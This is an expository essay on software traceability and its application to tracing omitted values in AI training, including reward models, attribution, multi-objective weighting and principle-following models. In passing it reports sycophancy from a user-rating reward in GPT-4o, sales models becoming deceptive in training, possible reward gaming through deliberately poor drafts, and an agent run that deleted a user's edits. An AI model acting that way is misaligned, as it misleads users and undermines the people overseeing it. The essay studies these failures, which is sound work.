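Developers can't find an unrecorded need by following recorded links, but they can start from a complaint and look for a requirement that covers it. If there isn't one, the gap is in the specification, and searching the code for a bug would waste time.

### What the links are worth

The best-known experiment on traceability gave 71 people real maintenance tasks from two software projects written by others. They did half of the tasks with links from requirements to code and half without. They sketched their solutions on paper, so the results depended on working out what to change and not on programming skill. *The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015) reports that people with links worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. The 50% is a relative increase. If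 people without links had solved four tasks in ten, people with links would have solved six.

This is good evidence that links help people navigate unfamiliar code. Developers who already know a program well might gain less, and the solutions were on paper, so they didn't have to run. The experiment also leaves out the work of creating the links and keeping them accurate. If a typical change takes ten hours without links and 7.6 hours with them, and the links take six hours a month to maintain, the team must make at least three such changes a month to save time, although fewer mistakes might justify the work sooner.

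In a follow-up study of medium to large open-source projects, researchers calculated how well each component's links supported a particular development activity, then compared this with the number of defects in the component. Components with more complete links had fewer defects. Mäder takes this as evidence that traceability improves quality, but the researchers only observed the projects. A careful team may both record its links and write better code, so adding links to a careless team's component might help less than the comparison suggests.

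### Why the links are often missing

In *When Traceability Goes Awry*, Fucci, Alégroth and Axelsson (2022) wanted to know why a large telecommunications company's testing effort didn't seem to match the quality of its products in use. They planned to compare the troublesome requirements with their tests, but nobody had recorded which tests belonged to which requirement. The company had far fewer of these links than they expected.

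The researchers then tried to link requirements to tests indirectly, through issue reports and code changes. The company's issue reports named the requirement they concerned, but only about 10% named a code change. Searching in the other direction, through developers' notes on their code changes, also produced few matches, because automated tools had filled in most of the notes. The study ended without answering its main question.

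Yet the company had thousands of developers, maintained millions of lines of code and kept its customers satisfied. Fucci and his co-authors suspect that its team structure and workarounds had taken the place of the links, and that academic writing may have overstated the need for such links. They still consider links between requirements and tests important, and advise companies to choose the links they need and schedule time to maintain them.

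Links also go out of date. If one team changes a shared component without knowing which of another team's documents refer to it, some links become slightly wrong, and many such changes can make the whole set unreliable. Even regulation doesn't prevent this. *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) describes an analysis of documents that medical device makers had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. The makers had all tried to follow the agency's traceability guidance, but almost all of the submissions had serious deficiencies, such as missing or redundant links.

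Tian, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Traceability on Software Maintenance and Evolution*, reviewed 63 studies and found that the main benefit of traceability was making change easier to manage, while the main drawback was the effort of creating and maintaining the links. They also called for stronger evidence from industry. Keeping every possible link is therefore hard to justify, but a team that keeps none may be unable to find out why its product is failing.

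### How well language models recover links

Teams would have less to maintain if software could automatically recover missing links between requirements and code. In *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) tested whether the August 2025 version of GPT-5 could do this on three projects whose correct links people had already identified. For each requirement, they gave the model all of the project's code, asked which files were relevant, and told it to prefer false alarms to missed links.

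On average, the model found 80.9% of the true links (recall), but only 17.8% of the links it proposed were correct (precision). An older method, which first shortlists the 20 files whose text is most similar to the requirement, had 42.3% recall and 43.6% precision with the same model.

The shortlist misses files that don't share the requirement's vocabulary. One requirement in a tourism program is that a tourist can leave feedback on a site, and six files help implement it. The older method found only two of them, both with wording close to the requirement's. It missed files with names such as "ControlData".

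The researchers also had one copy of the model argue for links and another argue against them, while a third judged. The table gives the results for the tourism program, which has 308 true links among 6,728 possible pairs of requirements and files.

| Method | True links found | False links proposed | Links for a person to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist, then model | 169 | 145 | 314 |
| One model with all the code | 269 | 872 | 1,141 |
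| Debate with a judge | 257 | 540 | 797 |

The debate reduced the checking by 30% and lost only 12 true links. On a drone project, it halved the checking but lost 76 of the 274 true links the single model had found. Newer models may well do better than this version of GPT-5, but these results support using a model to suggest links, not to certify that a list is complete.

The wording of both the requirement and the prompt affects the results. *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery* (Hey and Frattini, 2026) tested five recovery methods on 189 descriptions of how people use a program. Descriptions that mentioned the program's inner workings tended to be slightly easier to trace, even though guides to writing requirements discourage such details. In *TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026), asking whether a design "directly" fulfilled a requirement raised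 one model's precision from 38% to 49% without reducing its recall. A smaller model given a prompt with the same word rejected nearly every link.

Human checking doesn't necessarily correct these mistakes. In *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017), a collection of short papers, one group recalls that they had expected analysts to improve automatically generated sets of links, but their earlier experiment showed this to be false. *ReqToCode* (2026) proposes building the links into the code itself so that they don't have to be recovered later.

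Imperfect links can still be useful to AI agents that write code. *RepoTrace* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents given a series of new requirements for the same program. In failed rounds, 55% of the agents' file changes were to files that a human-written solution did not change. One agent rewrote a shared file to add a feature and accidentally left out an existing command. The researchers then gave agents a summary before each change, listing the files the new requirement probably concerned and the earlier work it might affect. With one model, the average reward per round, which required every old and new test to pass, rose from 0.163 to 0.371, and 57% fewer previously working features broke. The gains were much smaller with some other models.

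### A chain for an AI system

AI developers could keep a similar chain of links for each value, from its source to a clause in the behaviour specification, then to preference data, a reward signal, an evaluation before release, and monitoring afterwards.

In an invented example, some blind people who use a screen reader, a program that reads text aloud, complain that a chatbot's answers depend on layout and colour. One answer told a user to "compare the green cells in the right-hand column". The omitted value is that answers should make sense to someone listening to them. The developers check each link in turn.

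| Link | What the developers look for | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who needs this, and why | 60 complaints from people who use screen readers |
| Specification clause | A statement that covers the need | "Adapt the format to how the user will read the answer" |
| Preference data | Pairs where only one response works when read aloud | None among 50,000 pairs |
| Reward signal | Higher scores for responses that work when read aloud | No consistent difference |
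| Evaluation | A test before release | None |
| Monitoring | A count of such failures in use | None, because staff file the complaints under "other" |

The value is first missing from the preference data, so the developers should start by collecting pairs of responses that differ in how well they work with screen readers and asking people who use screen readers to judge them. Rewriting the clause would achieve little, because it already covers the need. Giving the reward model's score more weight wouldn't help either, because the score doesn't reflect the value. The developers can then train the reward model on the new pairs, check whether its scores improve, and then add the missing test and a category for complaints.

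The repair would depend on the finding. Suppose the data had contained 3,000 suitable pairs, and people had chosen the accessible response in 85% of them. If the reward model scored that response higher in only 55%, the fault would probably be in the reward model. If its scores matched people's choices but the chatbot still relied on layout, another reward, perhaps one for attractive formatting, might be outweighing those scores. If the specification had no suitable clause, the developers would first have to decide whether they wanted one.

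Even when no link in the chain is empty, the chain can still fail if one link works against the value, as the reward for user ratings did in GPT-4o's sycophantic update. So developers should also trace each reward backwards and ask what else it encourages. For example, one of OpenAI's rewards had a legitimate source, the optional Nerdy personality, but it also encouraged mentions of goblins, which nobody had asked for.

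Keeping such a chain for every sentence in a long specification would take a lot of work, and the chain would go out of date whenever someone replaced a dataset. The telecommunications company's experience suggests starting with the links between clauses and evaluations, which are the closest equivalent to links between requirements and tests. Labelling each new batch of preference data with the clauses it serves would also take little effort, and much less than matching them up later.

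### Where the chain breaks in a trained model

A trained model has no separate code for each value, so a value can be traced forward only as far as the training data and rewards. Nobody can simply read off what the model learned from them. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats this opacity as a separate source of misalignment, because people may be unable to check a system's behaviour even if its objective is right.

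Developers can partly trace a behaviour back to training by estimating how much particular examples or rewards contributed to it. The most direct method is to retrain the model without the suspected data and compare the results. This tests whether the data caused the behaviour, but each test requires another training run, and two runs can differ by chance even on the same data.

A cheaper method estimates the result without retraining. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, approximate how a behaviour would change if one example were missing:

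change in f ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here f is a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, n is the number of training examples, and L(z) is the model's error on example z. ∇ stands for how a quantity changes as the model's parameters change, and H describes how sharply the average error curves around the current parameters. If the result is negative, removing the example would make the behaviour less likely, so training on it had made the behaviour more likely.

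The formula assumes that training has minimised the average error and that removing the example changes the parameters only slightly. Developers usually stop training a language model before then, and they have to approximate H because it is far too large to calculate exactly. The results are therefore more useful for choosing which examples to inspect than for measuring exactly how much each one contributed to a behaviour.

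Testing one cause at a time can also mislead. Suppose a model flatters users in 5% of conversations when trained with neither dataset A nor B, 30% when trained with only one of them, and 32% when trained with both. Removing either one from the full set lowers the rate by only two points, so each looks almost harmless, although together they account for 27 points. Developers would have to remove both to see this, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of datasets.

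Tracing a behaviour is harder in reinforcement learning because the model generates the responses it learns from. Changing a reward early in training changes which responses the model produces later, so there is no fixed set of examples to remove. Developers can instead compare how a reward scores responses with and without the behaviour, as OpenAI did for the goblins. The comparison can show that the reward favours the behaviour, but not how much of the behaviour it caused.

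The most basic limit of attribution methods is that they can't identify omitted values, because they divide responsibility among data that exist. The chatbot in the example fails partly because no pairs taught it to write for listeners. Attribution might correctly trace its use of tables to thousands of training answers that contain them. Deleting those answers could make the chatbot worse for people who find tables useful, without teaching it when to avoid them. Checking which links in the chain are empty can reveal missing guidance, while attribution can help explain why the model behaves as it does without that guidance.

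### Accepting, rejecting or deferring a demand

Once the gap is found, the developers still have to decide whether to fill it. The complaints about the chatbot could lead to several demands, and each may need a different answer.

The developers could accept a demand for answers without tables or references to colour when a user mentions a screen reader. The need is clear, the specification already covers it, and other users lose nothing. The developers could reject a demand to remove tables for everyone, because many sighted users rely on them to compare figures. They might defer a demand that the chatbot detect screen readers automatically, because this requires inferring a disability that the user may not want to disclose. Before deciding, they could ask blind users whether they would prefer a setting instead.

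People keep experiencing the problem while a demand is deferred, so a deferred demand needs a date or a condition for reopening it, such as the result of that consultation. Otherwise, deferring it amounts to rejecting it without giving a reason. Rejections also need a recorded reason, so that staff can check whether it still applies if the same complaint returns a year later.

The decision also depends on how well developers can measure side effects. A software team can often estimate how much work a change will take from the files it affects. With a trained model, a developer may have to run a small trial to find out whether a new objective harms an existing one, so agreeing to test a demand doesn't commit the developer to releasing the result.

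### Changes outside the agreed process

Many changes never reach a formal decision. In *Managing Requirements Change the Informal Way*, Hussain, Zowghi and colleagues (2016) studied a software company with management in the United States and developers in Pakistan. The company had an official change process with request forms and an approval board. But developers often made changes that took up to about five hours without charging the client or going through the full process, and they didn't count changes to the look of the screen as changes.

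Many of these requests came from the company's chief executive, who represented the client in discussions with the developers. The developers found it hard to refuse him because he knew the client's business and culture and was also their boss. One manager described being asked for graphs one day, a particular type of graph the next, and a 3D graph the day after.

Developers broke the links by changing the code without updating the designs or test cases, so testers discovered the changes on the screen and reported them as bugs. The official workbook contained only 95 requirements, an estimated 20% of the total. The developers worked unpaid overtime to keep to the schedule.

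Hussain and colleagues argue that informal changes serve a useful purpose and that the process should allow for them. The developers later began to log the hours they spent on unbilled changes. The researchers studied a single project, mainly from the supplier's side, but its pressures are common enough that an AI company could easily face them too.

In an AI company, an informal change might be an extra sentence in the model's standing instructions, a new batch of examples or a small adjustment to a reward. The hours of work a change takes would be a poor way to decide whether it needs review, because an engineer can change a reward's weight in a minute and the change may affect every conversation the model has. A better rule would let staff make small changes quickly, but require them to record each one and rerun the same tests before release. Someone investigating a complaint could then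 at least find out what had changed.

### Who should decide

The chief executive in that project spoke for a client the developers rarely heard from directly. AI developers also rely on substitutes for the people their systems affect, such as paid labellers, product managers and reward models. Whoever chooses these substitutes has considerable power over which demands count.

LaCroix argues that a system is aligned only with particular people, to some degree, and can serve one group well while failing another. He calls the people who create, deploy, use or profit from a system "shareholders" and the people it affects "stakeholders", although in software engineering "stakeholder" usually covers both groups. The most serious conflicts arise when the people affected do not build or use the system.

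His main example is software that predicts where crime will happen. It learns from arrest records, which reflect where police have been as well as where crime occurs. Heavily policed areas produce more arrests, so the software sends more police there, which leads to still more arrests. Residents of these areas bear the consequences but have the least opportunity to correct the data or the objective.

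Averaging everyone's preferences doesn't resolve such conflicts. If one chatbot user in 100 listens to answers instead of reading them, and everyone votes on a single format, the listener will be outvoted. Developers can give different users different formats, but a city can't send police to a street for one resident and keep them away for the neighbour, so somebody has to decide whose interests take priority.

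There are good reasons to leave such decisions to the developer. It can act quickly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update within days. It can also test how a new objective affects the model's other behaviour, which outsiders usually can't do without access to the training process. When the developer decides, it is clear who is responsible for the result. Outside groups may represent only their most vocal members, or ask for something that would harm people who aren't present. LaCroix himself acknowledges that including more people can make an objective harder to define.

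But the developer also has an interest in the answer, because admitting that a value is missing may delay a release or reduce revenue. A company can call a demand unreasonable when the only problem is that meeting it would be expensive. Outsiders may also know things that the developer's tests don't measure. For example, a sighted engineer can check that an answer contains no tables, but a blind user can tell whether it makes sense when read aloud. LaCroix concludes that alignment needs continuing institutions through which affected communities can contest decisions about objectives and evaluations.

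His argument is conceptual and doesn't establish how much outside participation would improve a particular model. It is most persuasive where a system harms people who never chose to use it, because they can't protect themselves by switching to another product. The case for the developer's discretion is strongest for urgent changes that are easy to reverse. A developer could therefore withdraw a harmful update on its own authority, but give affected people a say before making a lasting choice between their interests and its customers'. Their say would be only a formality unless they could see the reasons for the decision and appeal to someone outside the team that made it.

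## Changing behaviour without retraining the model

Retraining a model to reflect a value its training left out takes time and can disturb its other behaviour, so it makes sense to look first for a correction that leaves its parameters unchanged. There are four main kinds.

| Correction | How quickly it works | What it can reach | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier version | About a day for GPT-4o | Only faults that the newer version introduced | Release the newer version again |
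| Edit the standing instructions | As soon as someone has written and tested a sentence | Behaviour the model can already produce when told to | Delete the sentence |
| Change the weights on existing objectives | Less than a millisecond, in a system built for it | The balance between values that already have scores | Put the old weights back |
| State a new objective in words | As soon as someone has written and tested a description, but each answer may need more computing | Values the model can understand from a description | Remove the description |

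All four are easy to reverse, but none of them reverses what the system has already done, such as deleting someone's files.

Restoring an earlier version is the safest choice when a recent update caused the problem, because the developer already knows how the old model behaves in use. But it also removes the update's improvements, and it doesn't help with a value that no version ever served. For example, if a chatbot has always relied on tables and colour, restoring last month's model won't help blind users.

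### Editing the standing instructions

A developer could instead add a sentence to the chatbot's standing instructions, such as "If the user mentions a screen reader, don't rely on tables or colour." This works only if the model follows the instruction every time. The operating procedures that spacecraft teams adopted in place of software changes had the same limitation.

Bell, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) that companies building products on someone else's commercial model may have no tool other than instructions. They also warn that an instruction may not be enough for a subjective principle. A model can easily check whether it used a table, but "be friendly" leaves much more to its judgement. Instructions can also be weak against a reward that favours the opposite behaviour. El and Zou's sales models, for example, became more deceptive in training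 despite instructions to stay truthful.

Besides instructions, the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) lists two ways to change a model's behaviour while it runs: altering its internal representations and changing how it selects the next piece of text. These can backfire too. *To Intervene or Not* (2026) looks at systems in which a second, better-aligned model suggests words whenever the main model has low confidence in its next word. The result was sometimes better than the main model alone and sometimes worse, depending on which model did the guiding.

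### Keeping the scores separate

Changing the weights on existing objectives is easy only if the system has stored a separate score for each one. Suppose a self-driving car can take a fast route, which scores 9 for speed and 5 for comfort, or a smooth one, which scores 6 and 9. With equal weights the totals are 7 and 7.5, so it takes the smooth route. If a passenger is in a hurry and the weights change to 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for comfort, the totals become 8.2 and 6.6, so it takes the fast route. If the car had stored only the original totals, it couldn't have calculated the new ones.

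Vamplew and colleagues make this argument in reply to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who had proposed that maximising a single reward is enough to produce every ability associated with intelligence. Silver and colleagues accept that a system may have many goals, but say that a single number can represent a weighted combination of them. They regard methods with several rewards as specialised solutions. Vamplew and colleagues answer that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one item.

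Some researchers favour multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from each score in a vector, or list. Such a system can learn many policies (ways of behaving) in advance, each the best for a different set of preferences, and switch between them almost immediately. It can also follow rules that no single score can represent, such as "safety always comes first, and speed only breaks ties". When something goes wrong, engineers can see which trade-off the system made.

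Separate scores may also help a system recognise a trade-off it has never encountered. In one example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could shut down safely until a person decides what to do. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act at once and report its choice for people to review.

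Vamplew and colleagues build this into a cycle of reviewing and adjusting. If the reviewers disagree with a trade-off, they select another policy without retraining. If the system misjudged how well an action would turn out, it needs more training. If the reviewers discover a new objective, they may have to change the system itself. So even strong supporters of vector rewards don't expect changing preferences to supply a missing value.

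The article presents an argument without experiments. Its case for flexibility is convincing, since flexibility follows almost directly from keeping more information. It is less clear how often a system would detect that a situation was new to it, since that depends on how well it can estimate its own uncertainty.

### A robot that apologises

In *AI apology* (2023), Harland, Dazeley and colleagues tested a version of this cycle in a simulated living room. A robot has to collect some rubbish and return home. It loses points for leaving a table out of place or running over a cat's tail. They designed two layouts of the room in which the robot can't finish the job without losing points for at least one of these.

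The robot learns policies for different priorities before it meets a user. Each objective has a threshold, the lowest score the robot should accept, and the robot tries to reach every threshold before improving anything further. The robot loses 50 points if a table is out of place, so a threshold of 0 for the table means the robot should always leave it in place, while a threshold of −50 means the robot can ignore it.

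After each action, the robot checks whether the user is upset. If so, it looks for something it just did that could explain this, apologises for it, and raises the threshold for the related objective. The robot learns nothing at this stage, because raising a threshold only switches it to another policy it already has.

When the user cared only about the cat, this worked very well in one of the layouts. With six of the eight starting combinations of thresholds, the robot went from never sparing the cat to always sparing it, and it still finished its job in nearly every trial. However, it now left the table out of place.

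In the other layout, with a user who cared only about the table, the robot found a less useful solution. From half of the starting combinations, it protected the table mostly by not collecting the rubbish. The share of runs that left the table in place rose by 70 to 90 percentage points, but the share in which the robot finished its job fell by 70 points. Few people would want a cleaning robot to give up its task this way, though Harland and colleagues consider doing so desirable where the harm would be serious.

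The most telling result came from a user who cared about both. In the layout where the cat was harder to avoid, the robot ran over its tail in every run. The robot correctly identified the reason in 99% of cases, but it had no policy that would fix the problem, so it repeated the mistake and apologised 800 times, the maximum possible.

The conditions were also easy, because the users were simulated, the robot could see their moods perfectly, and nothing else ever upset them. Even so, with one user and layout, the robot was only 8% to 29% accurate in the cases where it apologised. More importantly, the designers had to define every possible reason for a complaint in advance. If the user had disliked the robot's noise, which was not one of those reasons, the robot would have seen that the user was upset but found nothing to apologise for.

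*Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to systems with many users. The system would start with a policy that suits the average person, watch for reactions such as facial expressions, and move towards policies that seem to suit the current user. It would store each user's preferences for next time. People would not have to rate everything, but a frown is harder to interpret than a rating, and the paper describes the framework without testing it.

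Harland and colleagues also acknowledge that such a system corrects itself only after it has upset someone, so it may need to repair the harm as well as change its behaviour. Users also change their behaviour as they get to know a system, which leaves the system adjusted to the previous interaction. The paper does suggest that users' reactions could indicate objectives the system lacks. That would help developers notice that an objective is missing, much as an inefficient push can reveal that a robot arm is missing a feature, but it wouldn't supply the objective.

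### Changing the weights in a language model

The simplest way to offer different balances of helpfulness and harmlessness is to train a separate language model for each. This is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to make one model adjustable. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, state the weight of each goal in the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, they vary these weights and concentrate on the combinations the model currently handles worst.

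In one example, a user asks which animals they can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks and other game. With equal weight on helpfulness and harmlessness, it adds advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer. Training this model took 8.95 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 101.94 hours for 11 separate models, one for each balance tested.

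He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, train a similar model and report that it generalises to "unseen preferences", by which they mean new weightings of the same rewards. For example, a model trained at 70% and 50% helpfulness might also handle 60%. We can't infer from this how it would handle a value without a reward.

Lee and colleagues took a model trained on one pair of objectives and changed only the wording of its prompt to name another pair. Its answers covered a range of trade-offs four to five times as wide as the original model's answers to the same prompts. The model had apparently learned something general about acting on a stated preference. But the two pairs were harmlessness with helpfulness and humour with helpfulness, so only one objective in the new pair was unfamiliar.

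Another approach leaves the main model unchanged. In *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026), a second model proposes seven possible next steps in an answer, separate scorers rate each step for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the system chooses a step using the current weight for each score. Swapping a scorer or changing a weight takes 0.05 milliseconds. On a combined measure of the three objectives, the system scored 0.797, compared with 0.750 for the best of the five existing methods tested.

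But each scorer is a small add-on to the model, trained on preference data for its objective. The swap takes 0.05 milliseconds once the scorer exists, but for an omitted value, most of the work is collecting that data and training the scorer.

The weights can also be misleading. Karmakar and colleagues prove that, without a correction, a scorer's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much its scores vary. Suppose the seven candidates' helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and their safety scores have a standard deviation of 2. With weights of 0.5 each, safety has 20 times as much influence. A developer who raised the weight on helpfulness to 0.8 would see little change and might wrongly conclude that a value was missing. The system avoids this by rescaling the scores so that each scorer's vary by the same amount.

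### What no weights can do

No weights can separate two responses with identical scores, such as the two coding runs that each scored 0.8 for correctness and 0.9 for format although one of them deleted the user's edits. With weights w1 and w2, the difference between their totals is:

w1(0.8 − 0.8) + w2(0.9 − 0.9) = 0

Any rule that depends only on these scores receives the same two numbers for both runs, so it can't rank one above the other. This is true even if the rule keeps the scores in a vector, applies thresholds or puts one objective first.

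In practice, an omitted value is often partly correlated with something the system does score. Short answers tend to work better when read aloud, for instance, so developers might try to help blind users by giving brevity more weight. Suppose a chatbot chooses among three answers to a question about prices:

| | Helpfulness | Brevity | Works when read aloud (no score in the system) |
|---|---|---|---|
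| Long answer with a table | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Short paragraph | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| "See the green cells" | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.1 |

With weights of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for brevity, the long answer scores highest, at 0.85. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the short paragraph scores highest, at 0.76, and blind users are much better off. Encouraged by this, the developers might try 0.3 and 0.7. "See the green cells" then scores highest, at 0.85, and blind users are worse off than at the start. The developers could not tell from the scores that they had gone too far.

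The correlation between the total score and the omitted value limits how much reweighting can achieve. Suppose the system picks the answer with the highest total from seven candidates, and call the correlation ρ. If both the total and the omitted value follow a bell curve, this choice raises the omitted value by an average of 1.35ρ standard deviations. Scoring the value directly would raise it by 1.35. With a correlation of 0.5 the gain is 0.68, and with a correlation of −0.3 the omitted value falls by 0.41. Developers can choose weights that make ρ as large as possible, but its maximum depends on how well the known scores predict the value.

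They also have to measure the omitted value on at least a sample of answers to find these weights. Once they have such a measure, using it directly may work better.

### Stating a new objective in words

A language model has already learned what many values mean, so a description of a value might replace a new score for it. An early test of this was *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a separate model that rewrites another model's answers. It receives the question, the original answer and a list of objectives in words, and is instructed to improve the answer on those objectives. It needs only the answer's text from the other model, so it also works with models whose parameters are secret.

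Yang and colleagues trained the rewriter on pairs of answers labelled with which was better on each objective. If one answer was more honest but less helpful, the rewriter learned to turn the less honest answer into the more honest one when the list of objectives named honesty, and to do the reverse when it named helpfulness. This should teach it to follow the list instead of making the same improvements every time.

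They then added six objectives, one at a time, to the four the rewriter had been trained on. The new ones were that answers should be specific, factual, readable and fair, avoid repetition, and have a suitable length. The rewriter edited a 70-billion-parameter model's answers to 2,700 questions, and GPT-4 compared the edited answers with reference answers.

The seven-billion-parameter rewriter raised the share of answers that beat the reference by about 25 percentage points for specificity, 17.5 for readability and 14.5 for factuality. Across the six new objectives, an average of 48.5% of its answers beat the reference, compared with 61.25% for a 13-billion-parameter version. The smallest version, with 1.1 billion parameters, improved results on most of these objectives only a little. Results were generally better on the four trained objectives, so describing an objective to the model only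 partly replaced training on it.

"Factual" was not entirely unseen, because it is very close to truthfulness, one of the trained objectives. GPT-4 judged the results and had also provided the preference labels for the four trained objectives.

Developers can also give a description to the model that scores answers. An ordinary reward model learns one fixed standard for what counts as better from its preference data. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that reads a written principle, such as a preference for clear language without jargon, along with a question and several answers. The model then explains its reasoning, scores each answer and ranks them.

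The researchers wrote 200 principles and used 150 for training and 50 for testing. Four large language models, including GPT-4.1, judged how well answers followed each principle, and an algorithm combined their judgements into a ranking. Two people checked every ranking in the test set, and the researchers kept only those that both accepted. The result was 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs of answers.

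| Model | Pairs ranked correctly under new principles |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything (8 billion parameters) | 81.9% |
| The same base model without this training | 71.3% |
| Three ordinary reward models | 63.0% to 71.4% |

When Yu and colleagues removed the principles from both training and testing, accuracy fell to 67.4%, so the model was using them. When they trained the model to imitate the correct rankings instead of rewarding it for good ones, accuracy was 62.3%, below that of the untrained base model. When the model didn't write out its reasoning before the scores, accuracy was 73.9%.

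A scorer that judges answers against a written principle can apply a new value without retraining any model. The chatbot writes several answers, the scorer ranks them under the new principle, and the user sees the best. But every reply takes several times as much computing, and the method can't help if none of the answers is good. Yu and colleagues also used the scorer to train a chatbot on a single new principle and 2,000 prompts, which removes the extra computing per reply but requires training.

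The choice of principles affects how accurately a model judges answers. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to write their own principles before judging. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed, going from 76.1% to 75.9%, but it rose to 77.8% when the model used only principles that had led to correct judgements. Gemma, a smaller model, went from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and to 68.0% with the selected ones. But selecting principles this way requires knowing which judgements are correct, and developers may not know that for a value they have only just noticed.

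### Teaching a model to apply new principles

More recent work trains the chatbot itself to apply whatever principles it receives. The idea began as a prompting method, described in *Reflect* (2026), in which a model checks its own answer against written principles without any training. Bell and colleagues built on this by training models to write a draft, criticise it against the principles, decide whether to revise it and then give a final answer.

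Each training prompt came with a random selection from 125 principles, so the models couldn't memorise one set. Another model judged whether the revision was better than the draft. It also compared the draft with the original model's answer, because otherwise a model could earn rewards by writing a poor draft and then fixing it.

The researchers tested five trained models on 16 principles kept out of training. A judge preferred the trained models' answers in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with models given the principles as standing instructions, and in 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons with models that were prompted to criticise and revise their answers but had not had the training. The trained models also did better than both alternatives on medical and financial principles, although the training had covered neither field, and committed serious violations less often.

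This is stronger evidence than the 2024 results that a model can learn to follow new principles in general. But the 16 test principles came from the same collections as the training ones, and many were familiar ideas such as being friendly. A win rate also measures only which answer is better, not whether it is good enough. For example, the trained method could win most comparisons while leaving 30% of answers unusable for a blind listener, if the standing instructions left 40% unusable.

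### How these corrections go wrong

A description can be too vague for a model to apply as intended. If developers write "make answers accessible" for users who listen to the answers, a model might reasonably use simpler words but keep the tables. Yu and colleagues found that principles worked better when they set clear priorities and gave structured rules. "An answer must make sense to someone who can only hear it; after that, keep it brief" is harder to misread. In the MetaAligner tests, small models had more trouble with descriptions, particularly with length, so a description that works with a company's best model may fail with its cheaper one.

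Adding a new value can also harm performance on an old one. When Yang and colleagues added fairness to the list, the two larger rewriters produced answers that were fairer but less readable and less factual. Developers should therefore rerun their existing tests even after a one-sentence change. A shorter description of the new value, or one that applies only to some users, may avoid the loss.

A failure is hardest to notice when the judge has the same blind spot as the model. GPT-4.1 scored 82.5% on a test whose correct answers it had helped to produce, and RewardAnything had learned from labels made in much the same way. The two human checkers could reject a ranking but didn't write one. Similarly, a judge that processes text may give full marks to "compare the green cells", because the sentence is clear and correct as text. Bell and colleagues left legal principles out of their tests because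 they struggled to validate their judge in that field.

Human labels are a partial remedy. *RLBFF* (2025) describes a 487-example test for reward models that covers faults such as repetition and missing information, and uses only labels on which three people agreed. The test is a useful check on whether a reward model follows principles, but labels for a new value have to come from people who can judge it, such as blind users for answers read aloud.

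### When a temporary correction is enough

A temporary correction can be enough when the model already behaves well once told to, the remaining failures do little harm, and the developer controls every place where the correction has to apply. Suppose 1,000 conversations a day involve a screen reader, and a new instruction reduces the share of unusable answers from 40% to 2%, leaving 20 a day. The developer may never need to retrain the model if users can just ask again, but the instruction would not be enough if each failure deleted someone's files.

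An instruction can also be enough when only some people want the change, or when the need may not last. A school may want answers suited to young children, but other customers don't, so a permanent instruction in the school's own product is better than retraining the model for everyone.

Instructions become less dependable as they accumulate. Lee and colleagues found that their method's advantage was greatest on a dataset with longer prompts. They suggest that the rest of the prompt can dilute a stated preference's effect on the answer. A developer who adds an instruction for every complaint may eventually weaken the earlier instructions. Other companies that build on the model may also leave these instructions out.

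The correction also doesn't fix the cause of the problem. If a reward still favours attractive tables, the next model will learn to produce them too, and may do so more persistently. The developer should therefore record why each temporary correction exists and set a date for deciding whether to retrain. Until then, limiting what the model can access is safer than relying on an instruction where a failure could do permanent damage.

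## Adding the new objective by further training

To train a missing value into a model, developers need a signal that rewards it, and no such signal exists for a value nobody has measured. Robotics researchers have found a way to get one from people who know what they want but can't quantify it.

### Teaching a robot a feature it lacks

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and someone pushes the arm aside. The robot can work out that the features it knows explain the push poorly, but it can't tell what the person wanted. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) have the robot ask the person to teach it the missing feature directly.

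The person places the arm above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance feels safe. This produces a feature trace, a series of positions along which the feature steadily weakens. The person gives several traces in different directions and from different heights.

A small neural network then learns a function φ that gives each position s a value for the feature. It predicts the probability that position s has more of the feature than position s′:

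P(s > s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

Training adjusts φ so that earlier positions in a trace score higher than later ones. It also pushes the scores of all the starting points towards the same high value, and those of all the end points towards the same low value. A few traces provide many comparisons, because every pair of positions in a trace is a comparison. The traces in the experiments had 39 positions on average, which gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons per trace. Ten such traces give 7,410, plus 90 pairs of starting points and end points.

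The new feature enters the reward with a weight of zero, and the weight acts as a penalty. The robot then returns to the push it couldn't explain and applies its usual update rule. It multiplies the change in the feature's total along the path by the learning rate α and subtracts the result from the weight. If the push reduced the "near the laptop" total from 8 to 3 and α is 0.1, the weight rises from 0 to 0.5. The robot now plans a path that keeps away from the laptop.

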